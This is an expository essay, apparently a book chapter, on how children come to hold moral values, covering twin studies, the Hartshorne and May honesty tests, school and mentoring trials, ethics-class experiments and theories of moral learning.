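A father might lecture his identical twin daughters about thrift, leading one to save her pocket money and irritating the other so much that she spends hers at once. He has influenced both but made them less alike, so a twin study would count his influence as part of the non-shared environment. Kandler and colleagues note that siblings may experience or interpret the same parent differently. In Grusec and Goodnow's terms, one twin may perceive and accept a message that the other misunderstands or rejects. To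 detect this kind of influence, researchers have to measure what each child heard and how they interpreted it.

Parents' influence can also be counted in the genetic share. A calm boy is easier to reason with, so his mother explains more to him, and her explanations may teach him to think about other people's feelings. An identical twin would probably be calm too and get much the same treatment. Fraternal twins differ more in temperament, so their mother may treat them less alike. The resulting values would look heritable, even though the boys might not have acquired them without her explanations.

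Measurement error instead inflates the estimate for the non-shared environment. If a seven-year-old puts a sticker in the wrong pile by mistake and his answer differs from his twin's as a result, the difference counts as non-shared environment. Suppose that only 70 per cent of the variation in the invented answers about helping is real and the rest is noise. Dividing both correlations by 0.7 raises them to about 0.64 and 0.34. Heritability rises to 0.60 and the non-shared environment falls to 0.36, but the shared environment only goes from 0.03 to 0.04. Correcting for noise therefore does little to raise the estimated influence of the home.

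The non-shared environment is not a measure of moral autonomy. The corrected figure of 50 per cent for the German children probably still includes some error, because the correction relied on how consistently each child answered similar questions. A boy who had quarrelled with his sister that morning might have given low ratings to every description of a helpful person, and the correction would not have removed this error because his answers were consistent. The rest of the figure includes the effects of friends, illnesses and accidents, along with any conclusions the children reached by thinking for themselves.

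Like family surveys, twin and adoption studies miss whatever all the parents in a society teach. In the German study, mothers and fathers rated benevolence highest of the eight values and power lowest. Their children also rated power lowest, and rated benevolence about as highly as having fun. Parents may have taught their children that kindness matters more than being in charge, or schools may have, or people may tend to think so wherever they grow up. We can't tell which by comparing the twins with each other.

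Heritability also depends on how much homes differ, which matters when people cite it in the dispute over how AI systems could acquire human values. If genes contribute 4 units to the differences in some value across a country, homes contribute 4 and everything else contributes 2, heritability is 40 per cent. If all parents then start raising their children in the same way, the differences between homes disappear and heritability rises to 4 out of 6, or 67 per cent, although the contribution from genes is unchanged. Heritability could rise in this way even if the new upbringing made every child in the country kinder.

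## Trials of moral education and of changed surroundings

Twin studies describe how children differ under the upbringings they already get. To learn what a different upbringing would do, researchers have to change something in children's lives, preferably choosing the children at random, and then measure their behavior without relying on what they say about themselves.

Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and the psychologist Mark May ran the Character Education Inquiry in the 1920s and published its results between 1928 and 1930. The Inquiry raised the doubts about moral lessons that later trials tried to settle, but it wasn't a trial itself, because they didn't assign children to different kinds of teaching.

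### Catching children cheating

Hartshorne and May tested 10,865 pupils for about four hours each, and Fairchild (2006) describes their methods. In one, pupils took a vocabulary test and handed it in, and the researchers secretly copied their answers. At a later lesson, the pupils got their papers back with an answer key and marked their own work unsupervised. The copies showed who had improved their answers. In another, pupils tried to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut. A child who didn't peek had a 1 in 4,096 chance of solving one such puzzle three times in a row.

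To test for stealing, the examiner handed out numbered boxes of puzzles. Each box contained a dime that seemed to belong to a puzzle the class wasn't using, and the examiner later checked which boxes came back without the dime. To test for lying, the researchers asked the children whether they had cheated. One of their ten criteria for a good test was that the examiner should avoid deceiving the child, and they admitted that no technique met all ten.

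*Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (Hartshorne and May, 1927) compared pupils' answers on written tests of moral knowledge with their conduct. In one item, a boy called John cheats to help his class win a contest. Of 358 children, 299 said that John was wrong, but 216 of them (72 per cent) had cheated themselves, the same rate as in the whole group. Approval of John's cheating was more closely linked to cheating, but it was rare. Only 14 children thought he was right, and 13 of them had cheated.

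The written tests may be part of the problem. In another story, Henry sees a bully hit a small boy and knocks the bully down. In one sixth grade, 85 per cent of the pupils thought Henry was right, as did 45 per cent of a class of graduate students in education. Hartshorne and May gave full marks only to children who called him wrong, because many conventional answers offended their own sense of right and wrong. A child could therefore score low because she disagreed with them about hitting a bully, and such a score is weak evidence of whether she would use an answer key.

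In the Inquiry, children enrolled in Sunday schools behaved more honestly than the others, although people often cite it as showing that religious teaching made no difference to honesty. Members of clubs that claimed to teach honesty cheated about as much as non-members. We can't infer the effect of the teaching from either comparison, because honesty also correlated with a family's social and economic position, and families choose whether to send a child to Sunday school. Hartshorne and May concluded that the usual ways of teaching ideals "probably do little good and may do some harm", but acknowledged that they had run no conclusive experiments.

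### Honest classrooms

Moral knowledge predicted conduct much better when Hartshorne and May compared whole classrooms. The table gives some of their correlations. In the first three rows, a negative correlation means that those who knew more cheated less.

| Conduct | Test of moral knowledge | Correlation between pupils | Correlation between classrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating with an answer key | Choosing what to do in a situation | −0.18 | −0.80 |
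| Cheating with an answer key | Judging whether a misdeed was excusable | −0.15 | −0.53 |
| Cheating with an answer key | Tracing consequences to causes | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Helping with class projects | Recognising one's duties | +0.26 | +0.69 |
| Helping with class projects | Tracing consequences to causes | +0.24 | +0.71 |

If each class were a random group of pupils, the two columns would be about the same. Correcting for chance errors in individual scores, some of which cancel out in class averages, only moved the −0.18 in the first row to −0.24. Differences in intelligence between classes didn't explain the gap either, since the −0.80 was still −0.73 after the researchers allowed for them. These figures are rough because each rests on 12 to 16 classrooms, and one of them goes against the pattern.

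A correlation between pupils combines what happens between classrooms with what happens inside them. If a share *u* of the variation in knowledge and a share *v* of the variation in cheating lies between classrooms, then

*r* = *b*√(*uv*) + *w*√((1 − *u*)(1 − *v*))

where *b* is the correlation between classroom averages and *w* is the correlation among classmates. Suppose both shares are 20 per cent, *b* is −0.80 and *w* is zero. Then *r* is −0.16, close to the −0.18 in the table. So the results could look like this even if, within any one classroom, the child who knew more was just as likely to cheat as the child at the next desk.

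Hartshorne and May thought that something the class had in common, such as its traditions, its teacher or its school, improved both what the children knew and what they did. They were reluctant to call this growth in character, because the children's knowledge didn't seem to be guiding their conduct. A child who is honest because her class is honest may stop being honest when she changes schools. Classmates may also be alike because they come from similar homes.

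### Is there such a thing as an honest child?

Hartshorne and May also concluded that honesty is not a single trait. A boy who altered his answers might leave the dime alone, and one test of honesty correlated with another at only about 0.2. Cheating also depended on circumstances. Time's *Cheater Children* reports that only 3 per cent of the 245 Manhattan pupils in an early study by May cheated when teachers watched them closely, but cheaters took the opportunity when the teachers left or stopped paying attention.

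Later psychologists found more consistency in the same data. In 1963 Roger Burton reanalysed the more reliable tests and found a modest general tendency to be honest or dishonest. Others pointed out that a single test is a poor measure of a child's honesty. If single tests correlate at *r*, the averages of two sets of *k* tests should correlate at *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If *r* is 0.2 and each set has ten tests, the averages should correlate at 0.71. So some children are reliably more honest than others over many occasions, even though it is hard to predict whether a given child will cheat on a single test.

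This weakens the argument that schools can't teach honesty because no such trait exists. It doesn't show that schools can teach it, since the trait might come from genes or from home.

### Seven programmes in American schools

In the largest federal trial of character education, researchers randomly assigned American primary schools either to run one of seven programmes or to carry on as usual. The trial covered 84 schools and 6,660 pupils. *Study Finds Few Benefits in Character Education* (Sparks, 2010) lists the seven programmes, which include Positive Action, Second Step and Love in a Big World. *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (Ruby and Doolittle, 2010) reports the results for one cohort, which the researchers followed from the start of third grade in 2004 to the end of fifth grade in 2007.

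The researchers measured 20 outcomes in four areas: social and emotional development, behaviour, academic work and the atmosphere of the school. The programmes produced no overall improvement. In the first two years, teachers in the programme schools felt more supported by their pupils, but Education Week (2010) reports that this effect had faded by the third year.

The trial compared more character education with less, because the comparison schools were teaching it too. Depending on the year, 68 to 72 per cent of teachers in the programme schools reported using a related activity for a character goal, compared with 20 to 36 per cent in the comparison schools. Greta Massetti, who ran the Buffalo part of the trial, told On Board that schools there used common strategies whether or not they were in the study (*Study questions effectiveness of character education*, 2010). She considered the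 lack of data on what caused any difference a weakness and said the study needed replication.

The programmes also left much of the school day unchanged, including teachers' own practices, such as modelling politeness or letting pupils take part in decisions. In laboratory experiments, children have often followed what an adult does more than what the adult preaches, so adding lessons without changing how teachers behave is perhaps the least promising form of moral education. Hartshorne and May had instead recommended that schools worry less about techniques for teaching honesty and reorganise their ordinary work so that pupils regularly practised acting for the common good.

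A combined result can hide one good programme among six poor ones. Positive Action had received the highest ratings in an earlier federal review, though according to Education Week (2007) that review found only 18 studies, covering 13 programmes, good enough to consider. The trial divided 84 schools among seven programmes, so each programme was tested in about six schools and compared with about six others, which was too few to show much about any one programme.

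### Hundreds of other studies

The average result in published research is more favourable. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Character Education Programs* (Brown, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) combined 214 studies with 307,512 participants and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.19 to 0.28. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in a programme would do better than about 59 per cent of comparison pupils.

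The two results conflict less than they appear to. In the federal trial, the programmes raised the share of teachers using character activities by roughly 40 percentage points. If such activities improve outcomes by 0.24 standard deviations for the children who get them, the two groups of schools should have differed by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which is easy to miss.

The 0.24 may also be too high. Oldham (2025) reviewed the quality of character-education research and found that 70 per cent of the intervention studies had not assigned participants at random. Only 7 per cent had an active control, a comparison group that did some other activity instead of carrying on as usual. Of all the quantitative studies, 72 per cent didn't use a valid measure. Without random assignment, pupils in a programme may do better partly because a headteacher keen enough to adopt it also runs a kinder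 school. And pupils who have just spent a term on respect know what to write about it on a questionnaire, just as the children in Bryan and Walbek's study knew to preach generosity.

Brown and colleagues found larger effects for single sessions and for mentoring. The single-session result is odd if character builds up through repeated lessons, but researchers may have measured those effects sooner, before they had time to fade.

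Studies of "character" also measure success by very different outcomes, from marks to self-esteem. *Social and Emotional Learning Programs and Students' Prosocial Behavior* (2026), a meta-analysis of school programmes, uses a narrower outcome. It looks at voluntary behaviour intended to benefit others, which is closer to moral conduct than marks or self-esteem are.

Asking children to work out their own values hasn't clearly worked better than telling them what is right. In "values clarification", popular in American schools in the 1970s, teachers helped pupils state and examine their values without recommending any. ASCD's *Synthesis of Research in Search of Effective Character Education* reports that for any given outcome, seldom more than 20 per cent of studies of the method found the change its supporters had predicted.

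### A mentor for a year

Some researchers have changed the people a child spends time with rather than the lessons. In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned German primary-school children from disadvantaged families to have a mentor for a year or to have none. The mentors were volunteers, mostly university students, who had no moral curriculum to teach and spent about an afternoon a week with one child, cooking, playing or going on trips.

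The children with mentors became more prosocial than the others, on a measure that combined altruism, trust and everyday consideration for other people. The difference was still there at Kosse and colleagues' two-year follow-up. tbd's *Study Shows That Mentoring Eliminates Social Inequality*, which covers an early version of the research, reports that mentoring completely made up for several of the effects of growing up in a poorer family.

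This is good evidence that people outside the family can change how a child treats others, because mentors were assigned at random. Twin studies would barely detect such an effect, since few children in an ordinary sample have a mentor.

We know less about why mentoring worked. In the same research, children were more prosocial when their mothers were, and when they and their mothers did more together, so the mentors may have given some children an example or attention they lacked. The mentors presumably also talked about fairness, for example when a child cheated at cards. ECONtribute's *Mentoring improves educational outcomes for socially disadvantaged children* (2026) describes research by three members of the same team, which found that mentoring can also narrow the gap between the shares of richer and poorer children who enter the academic track of secondary school. A child who is doing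 better generally may find it easier to be generous. Part of the measure also came from mothers, who knew whether their child had a mentor, and this may have influenced their answers.

### Preschool and ideas of fairness

*The Effect of Early Childhood Education on Social Preferences* (Cappelen, List and colleagues, 2020) compared American children randomly assigned at age three or four to a full-time preschool, a programme for their parents, or neither. At ages six to eight, the children chose how to divide real rewards.

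Preschool made the children more egalitarian, while the parenting programme made them care more about efficiency relative to fairness. For example, a child might choose between giving two other children four stickers each and giving one ten and the other two. An egalitarian child would prefer the equal split, while a child who cares most about efficiency would prefer the unequal one because it gives out four more stickers in total.

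Surroundings in early childhood affected what children thought was fair several years later, and the two programmes moved their views in different directions. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that differences in the institutions people pass through may help to explain why their views of fairness differ. A preschool teacher spends much of the day making sure that everyone gets a turn and a biscuit, so the children might have learned to favour equality from how the preschool was run. But she also tells them to share many times a day, and the trial doesn't separate the effect of this instruction from the effect of the routine.

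Adults disagree about how much equality matters, so neither result is clearly a moral improvement. These children learned a particular view of fairness, but it is harder to say whether they became better at making moral judgements.

### An hour on the ethics of meat

There was little reason to expect moral argument to change behavior much. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found only four usable data sets on whether university ethics teaching changes what students do, two on honesty in the laboratory and two on donations to student charities. They suggested no overall effect.

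For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), the philosophers Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran a trial with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. They assigned students to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. The students read a philosophy article on their topic, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes in a group led by a teaching assistant. The researchers then checked records of what students bought on campus rather than relying on what they said they ate.

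According to preliminary results reported in Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, the group that studied meat cut it from 52 to 45 per cent of their meal-plan spending, while the control group did not cut back. The researchers saw no rebound in the two months for which they had data.

The three philosophers disagree about the cause. Scientific American reports that Schwitzgebel suspects social influence mattered most. He suggests that a teaching assistant or classmate may have mentioned being vegetarian and made it seem normal. He ranks the video second and rational argument last. Cokelet and Singer think reason may have played a bigger part. The psychologist Nina Strohminger, who was not involved in the study, finds it hard to believe that one day in class did so much, and suspects that another small nudge could undo the effect.

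In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, and showed half of them footage from factory farms. The students again ate less meat. This design can isolate the effect of the footage, but every student both read the argument and discussed it, so the design can't separate the effect of the reasoning from the influence of the other people in the discussion.

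These students were adults, which limits what we can learn about children from the trial. They could follow a philosophy article, and unlike most children they bought their own lunch. They'd also had about eighteen years to come to care about animals. The article could show them that what they ate conflicted with something they already believed, which is easier than getting someone to care about suffering in the first place.

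### Lessons, arguments and company

We can't conclude from these trials that company changes children and lessons don't, because the comparison is unfair to lessons. Mentored children each had an adult to themselves for an afternoon a week, while the control children had no mentor. Children in the seven programmes shared a teacher with the rest of their class, and the children they were compared with were getting some of the same lessons. The trials also measured different outcomes. A fair comparison would give children the same hours of adult attention, with or without moral instruction, and then give them all a test like the planted dime.

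The trials are better evidence about repeating familiar rules than about explicit instruction in general. Most of the children in the Inquiry could already say that John was wrong to cheat, so they had little to learn from another lesson on honesty. The students in the ethics class heard an argument about something they did every day and may never have questioned. That could be why an hour of discussion changed what they bought, while three years of character lessons made no measurable difference to how pupils behaved. If so, explicit instruction is most useful when it points out something the learner has missed, such as how animals raised for meat live.

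All the children in these trials had grown up hearing that they shouldn't lie, steal or hit, and no trial took that teaching away. The trials therefore measured what a little more teaching, or a new adult, adds to a great deal of earlier teaching. They can't show how honest a child would be if nobody had ever told her that honesty mattered.

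## Theory: how moral rules could be learned from little teaching

It would be unethical to raise children without moral correction to see what they come to believe, so theorists have instead asked whether what children hear and see is enough to explain what they end up knowing. Those who think it isn't conclude that part of morality must be inborn. Their critics reply that children get more evidence than it seems, or that they can infer a lot from a little evidence.

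### The poverty of the moral stimulus

The idea that people are moral by nature goes back at least to 1725, when Francis Hutcheson wrote, in a passage Prinz quotes in *Is Morality Innate?*, that the "Author of Nature" gave us a moral sense to direct our actions. The modern argument borrows from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that the speech children hear is too patchy to teach them grammar, so they must be born with some of its structure. The philosopher Susan Dwyer applied this reasoning to morality in 1999, and the legal scholar John Mikhail defended it in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008). The version of the argument below is based on the general form given in *Origins of Moral Psychology*.

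1. Young children command certain moral distinctions.
2. To learn these distinctions from experience alone, they would need a particular kind of evidence.
3. They don't get that evidence.
4. So they don't learn the distinctions from experience alone.
5. Whatever children don't learn from experience alone depends partly on inborn structure.
6. So some of the structure of morality is inborn.

The usual example is the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. A runaway train is about to kill five people. In one story, someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one man. In another, someone can save the five only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Rottman and Young report in *Mechanisms of Moral Development* that most adults accept pulling the lever and reject pushing the man, though they often can't give a coherent reason. Pellizzoni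 and colleagues found the same pattern in children aged three to five, using versions of the stories suited to their age.

According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect but not as a means. The man on the side track dies as a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if he weren't there. The man on the footbridge is the means of saving them, because his body stops the train. Presumably very few parents explain this distinction to their four-year-olds.

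But only the second story involves pushing somebody, and four-year-olds have often been told not to push. Rottman and Young mention the "contact principle", that physical contact makes a harm worse, as an alternative explanation. If the children relied on it, the experiment doesn't show that they can distinguish means from side effects. In a better test, someone would use a man as a means without touching him, for example by opening a trapdoor under him from a distance.

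Mikhail also argues that even young children's moral competence resembles a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, tort, contract and agency. In his view, neither explicit instruction nor any known process of imitation or socialisation can explain it. A child who protests that she didn't mean to, or that her brother started it, is using something like the legal ideas of intent and provocation. But she may have learned both excuses by hearing her brother use them.

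Nativists usually claim that learning such things from experience is improbable, not impossible. Their argument therefore depends on the second and third premises, which are claims about what children need and what they get. Linguists have had trouble establishing such claims even for grammar. *Origins of Moral Psychology* cites a 2002 review by Pullum and Scholz, which found that the argument still lacked a single good example, and identifies only one since. Morality might provide better examples than grammar, but moral nativists can't rely on the argument having succeeded in linguistics.

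### What might be inborn

Nativists disagree about what children are born with. The proposals Heyes lists include specific rules, such as the one against sex with a sibling; broad categories of evaluation, such as care and purity; and a disposition to separate moral rules from conventional ones. Hardly anyone thinks children are born with a finished morality. In one version of nativism, modelled on Chomsky's later work, everyone inherits the same principles, and each culture adjusts the settings of those principles.

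Rottman and Young prefer to compare morality with taste. Children like sugar with little encouragement but have to learn to like coffee or chilli, and how much they learn to like depends on what people around them eat. They suggest that babies likewise have ready-made moral intuitions, which culture strengthens or weakens. As evidence, they point to religious and sexual taboos. Breaking these taboos, like breaking the Arab village children's rule about teachers' first names, harms no obvious victim whose distress a child could notice.

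Such taboos are weak evidence for inborn intuitions, however, because a child could learn them by seeing relatives' disgust. To support the comparison with taste, researchers would have to show that children learn some taboos more easily than others even when adults express equal disgust at all of them.

### Do children get too little evidence?

Adults seldom correct a toddler's grammar, but they do object when he bites someone. Critics of moral nativism, including Chandra Sripada, have argued that morality is much easier to learn than grammar because adults tell children what is forbidden and punish them for doing it. The counts of mothers' interventions at home suggest that a toddler may face thousands of objections to harm in a year or two.

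Mikhail replies that Sripada is mistaken about what children learn. If morality consisted of commands such as "share your toys", he argues, parents could teach it by repeating them, but no number of such commands would teach a child the difference between a means and a side effect. He is right that commands don't state this distinction, but adults' reactions may still contain information about it. A mother who scolds her son for kicking his sister, and says "never mind" when he trips over her, gives him two examples in which the injury is similar but the intention differs. Nativists would have to show that such pairs are too rare to learn from, which they can't do just by counting moral lessons.

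Another critic, Sterelny (2010), accepts in *Moral Nativism* that the capacity for moral thought develops reliably and is probably an adaptation. But he attributes this reliability to how adults organise children's learning environment, which involves more than correcting them. Adults might, for instance, serve equal slices of cake, referee turns on the swing and choose stories in which greedy characters come to a bad end. Each generation would then develop similar moral ideas because adults recreate similar conditions for their children. Sterelny also thinks that nativists have no plausible account of what explicit moral judgement is for.

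Heyes adds that adults also give children evidence unintentionally, through their tone of voice, expressions and choice of words. A parent's face probably looks different when a child throws a cup than when he drops one, so children could learn about intention from people who never mention it.

Heyes also doubts some of the evidence for inborn moral emotions, such as the fact that newborns cry when they hear other babies cry. If this were early empathy, their own cries should not affect them most. But in a 1971 study, newborns cried more at recordings of their own cries than at another newborn's, and less at the cries of a six-month-old. Heyes suggests that a baby learns to connect the sound of crying with distress by hearing itself cry when it is upset. One old experiment can't support much, but claims about innateness need this kind of check.

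### Narrow rules and wide ones

Another answer is that children learn the distinctions they draw from little direct evidence because they are very good at inference. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, base their account on the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how people learn words. When several rules fit the examples, the principle favours the one that covers the fewest cases.

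May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates this kind of inference with dice. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, and every roll is below six. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the ten-sided one would have had to land below six twelve times in a row. The chance of any particular sequence is (1/6)¹² with the six-sided die and (1/10)¹² with the ten-sided one, so the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely.

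For rules, suppose that *h* is a possible rule and |*h*| is the number of kinds of case it forbids. If each example is a random pick from those kinds, then *n* examples that fit the rule have the likelihood

(1/|*h*|)ⁿ

A boy whose mother objects to mess in the hall might consider two rules. The narrow rule forbids four things: dropping his own coat, shoes, bag or toys there. The wide rule forbids eight, because it also forbids leaving his sister's coat, shoes, bag or toys where she dropped them. His mother scolds him three times, each time for something he dropped himself. The likelihood of this is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/8)³, or 1 in 512, under the wide one. If he began by thinking the two rules equally likely, the odds are now 8 to 1 that the rule is narrow, so he can infer that he is probably allowed to ignore his sister's shoes, even though nobody has told him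 so.

A single scolding over his sister's shoes would rule out the narrow rule. His earlier beliefs matter too. If he had at first thought the wide rule ten times as likely, the odds would still favour it by 10 to 8 after three examples.

This is how Nichols explains the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, since the harms a person does are only some of the harms she could prevent. The same reasoning applies to the distinction between intended and foreseen harm. May gives the example of one pupil who makes a classmate cry to create a diversion, and another who sets off the fire alarm knowing that it will make a classmate cry. A rule against intentionally making someone cry forbids only what the first pupil does, so it is narrower than a rule against knowingly making someone cry. If every example a child meets involves intended harm, she has reason to prefer the narrower rule.

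The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the examples are drawn at random from everything the rule forbids. But a mother mostly comments on what her son has just done. If toddlers constantly drop things and rarely get the chance to deal with anyone else's mess, she will scold him for dropping things whichever rule she holds. The three scoldings are then equally likely under both rules, and the odds stay at 1 to 1. So besides showing that adults mostly correct children for what they do, researchers need to know how often children let something bad happen in front of an adult who says nothing.

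May raises the further difficulty that many ordinary moral rules are wide. People can wrong each other without intending to, by leaving debts unpaid or dishes unwashed, or by forgetting birthdays. A learner can acquire a wide rule from suitable examples, so these cases don't refute Nichols, but his theory has to explain wide rules as well as narrow ones.

### Learning invented rules

Nichols and colleagues tested the idea by giving people examples of somebody breaking an unfamiliar rule and asking which other cases broke it. Judgment Misguided's *Learning social rules* (2016) reports that when the examples showed people causing an outcome, participants extended the rule to other actions with bad outcomes, but not to failures to prevent such outcomes. The size principle predicts this pattern, but we would also expect it if people simply assume that rules are about actions.

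Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, note that participants needed only one example of a person intentionally causing the outcome to infer that the rule didn't cover allowing it. In the invented hall, one scolding yields odds of only 2 to 1, so the size principle alone doesn't explain such confidence.

Ayars and Nichols consider two explanations. People may have an innate bias towards rules about actions, or they may have learned from earlier rules what rules are usually like. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this kind of learned generalisation an "overhypothesis". Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found each bag to be all one colour needs only one marble to guess the colour of the next bag. Likewise, someone who has met hundreds of rules about what not to do may need only one example to interpret a new rule. Ayars and Nichols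 favour this second explanation. But adults have had plenty of time to form an overhypothesis, so evidence that they can do so doesn't show whether a three-year-old has.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) had 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight see people from unfamiliar groups break a new rule, and asked them whom the rule applied to. If all the offenders come from one group, the size principle favours a rule that applies only to that group. Adults and the older children took this evidence into account, but the five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone, whatever they had seen. Overall, participants judged that rules applied more widely than an unbiased calculation would suggest.

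Partington and colleagues conclude that people can acquire narrow, tribal rules without any inborn tribal bias. But the age difference counts somewhat against the wider theory. If children under seven don't yet use this kind of evidence about whom a rule binds, three-year-olds are less likely to have used it to work out the doctrine of double effect. Children might learn from such evidence about actions before they can do so about groups, but someone would have to test that.

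*Rational rules*, a later book by Nichols, extends the approach to the belief that whatever no rule forbids is permitted. Mikhail had treated this belief as part of an innate moral grammar. According to May, Nichols thinks that children could learn it from how people teach. If a helpful adult lists what is forbidden in the kitchen and leaves out the biscuit tin, the child can reasonably infer that biscuits are allowed. A child who had heard only permissions should instead infer that anything not mentioned is forbidden.

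Nichols also suggests that learners judge how widely a moral claim holds by how far people agree about it. An Australian child who learns that July is a winter month may realise that this isn't true everywhere when she sees films in which July is summer. In the same way, she may treat "Stealing is wrong" as true everywhere because everyone seems to agree, and "Don't marry your cousin" as applying only to some people because others disagree. This could partly explain why people distinguish moral from conventional rules, without assuming an inborn category of the moral. It would also mean that a child could wrongly treat a local prejudice as universal because she had never met anyone who disagreed with it.

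Nichols still thinks that children acquire the basic rules largely because adults state them, and that it would be sadistic to train a child with rewards and punishments instead of just telling her the rule. But adults don't need to teach how broadly each rule applies. May thinks children learn more from experience than Nichols allows, because parents who forbid lying rarely list the exceptions. A child may learn about white lies by noticing that nobody punishes them and that she doesn't much mind hearing them.

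### Working out whom people care about

Nichols's learner interprets rules that other people already hold. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes a learner who can do without stated rules and may end up with values that nobody around her holds. She watches how people choose when one person's welfare conflicts with another's, and infers from those choices what they care about. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”* (2019) proposes that this ability to model other minds makes up for the lack of explicit moral information in what we perceive.

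In the model, a person *i* values an outcome according to

*U*ᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)*R*ᵢ + γᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ*R*ⱼ

where *R*ᵢ is her own welfare, *R*ⱼ is the welfare of another person *j*, and γᵢ is how much she cares about others compared with herself. The weight αᵢⱼ is how much *j* in particular counts for her. She doesn't need a separate opinion about everyone she might meet, because she can work out the weight from

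αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ *w*ᵢₚ*f*ₚ(*i*, *j*)

Here *f*ₚ is 1 if a given relationship holds between them and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ᵢₚ is how much she thinks that relationship matters. The model has six relationships: being oneself, being kin, belonging to the same group, being a person at all, having helped each other directly, and belonging to a wider circle of people who cooperate. The term φᵢⱼ covers any special feeling for *j* that these don't explain, such as a baby's attachment to her mother.

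Suppose a woman puts a weight of 0.4 on kin, 0.2 on her own group and 0.1 on people in general. Her sister belongs to all three categories, so she counts for 0.7, while a foreign stranger counts for 0.1. The woman will usually help her sister unless the stranger would gain more than seven times as much. Someone who sees her make several such choices can infer her weights, as in inverse reinforcement learning, and then predict how she will treat a cousin she has never met.

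The learner in the model also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so what she learns about one neighbour helps her understand the next. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 people in two groups. The learner mostly saw choices made by her relatives and her own group, and no two were exactly alike. She soon estimated the weights of her family and group well, but remained quite uncertain about those of outsiders.

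The learner needed no lessons, but in the published simulations she observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, each a clear trade-off with known gains and losses. A real child often can't tell who gains what. The model also gives the learner her list of relationships in advance. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say she might have learned the list or been born with it, and they treat the inclination to give some weight to other people's welfare as part of a universal human core. So the model needs some inborn moral structure, though less than Mikhail proposes.

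### Resemblance without copying

In Grusec and Goodnow's terms, the learner has so far only perceived other people's values. For acceptance, the model supposes that she wants her weights to be close to those of the people she values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this "external alignment". She chooses the weights *w*ₚ that make

Σᵢ αᵢ Σₚ (*w*ₚ − *w*ᵢₚ)²

as small as possible, where αᵢ is now how much she values person *i*. If we hold the αᵢ fixed for a moment, the best choice for each weight is an average of other people's weights in which those she values more count for more. Suppose she values her mother three times as much as her neighbour. Her mother puts 0.1 on people in general and the neighbour puts 0.5 on them. The girl will settle on (3 × 0.1 + 0.5)/4, or 0.2.

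Her values could develop in the following steps.

1. She starts out attached only to her mother. From her mother's choices, she infers that family and town matter a great deal and outsiders very little.
2. She adopts these weights, because she doesn't yet value anyone else.
3. Since she now cares about the town, she begins to value her neighbours, and so to take their weights into account as well.
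4. She ends up somewhere between her mother and the neighbours. The stronger her attachment to her mother, the closer she stays to her.

The girl resembles her mother without having copied anything her mother did. A child who had only memorised her mother's actions would not know what to do in a new situation, whereas this girl can apply her weights to people and choices her mother has never encountered. But she holds these values because her mother does, so they are still transmitted. The model shows how children could learn values without moral lessons, but it gives no reason to think they learn them independently of their parents' values.

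### Where new values come from

If children only averaged the values around them, no generation could care about people whom nobody had cared about before. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore add "internal alignment", a wish to make one's principles fit one's feelings about particular people. The learner adjusts her weights to reduce

Σᵢ (αᵢ − Σₚ *w*ₚ*f*ₚ)²

which measures the gap between how much she actually values each person and how much her principles say she should.

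A girl might give her own group a weight of 0.4 and people in general a weight of 0, so that each neighbour counts for 0.4 and each of four outsiders for nothing. If she then befriends one of the outsiders and comes to value him at 0.4, the weights that best fit her feelings become 0.3 for her group and 0.1 for people in general. Her neighbours still count for 0.4, because they belong to both categories, but the three outsiders she has never met now count for 0.1 each.

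Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this with a father who disapproves of homosexuality and discovers that his own child is gay. May thinks something similar explains much of the change in American attitudes to gay people, which happened across too many age groups to be mainly due to one generation replacing another. He adds that the change looks quite unlike statistical learning of rules, since many people seem to have noticed a conflict between loving their gay relatives and rejecting other gay people.

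Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that the father might instead treat his child as an exception or come to love the child less. People can also live with inconsistency for years. The model explains what happens if someone resolves the conflict by changing his principles, but not when he will do so.

To see how values might change across a society, the researchers ran simulations in which nearly everyone began by caring about kin and group. In each generation, some people formed an attachment to someone besides their caregiver. When these attachments were random, values hardly changed if 5 per cent of people formed one, but became impartial after many generations at 15 per cent and after only three at 25 per cent. When people mostly became attached to those they already met, the change took around ten generations even at 25 per cent. Without internal alignment, values changed little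 or not at all at any of these rates.

In another simulation, people who began with impartial values kept them even though they formed attachments mainly within their own group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that moral progress may work like a ratchet, because someone who already values everybody can make friends in her own group without any conflict with her values. But that simulation included only friendships. When the researchers made a single impartial learner hate somebody, her values narrowed. A society with enough feuds or crime might well become less impartial again.

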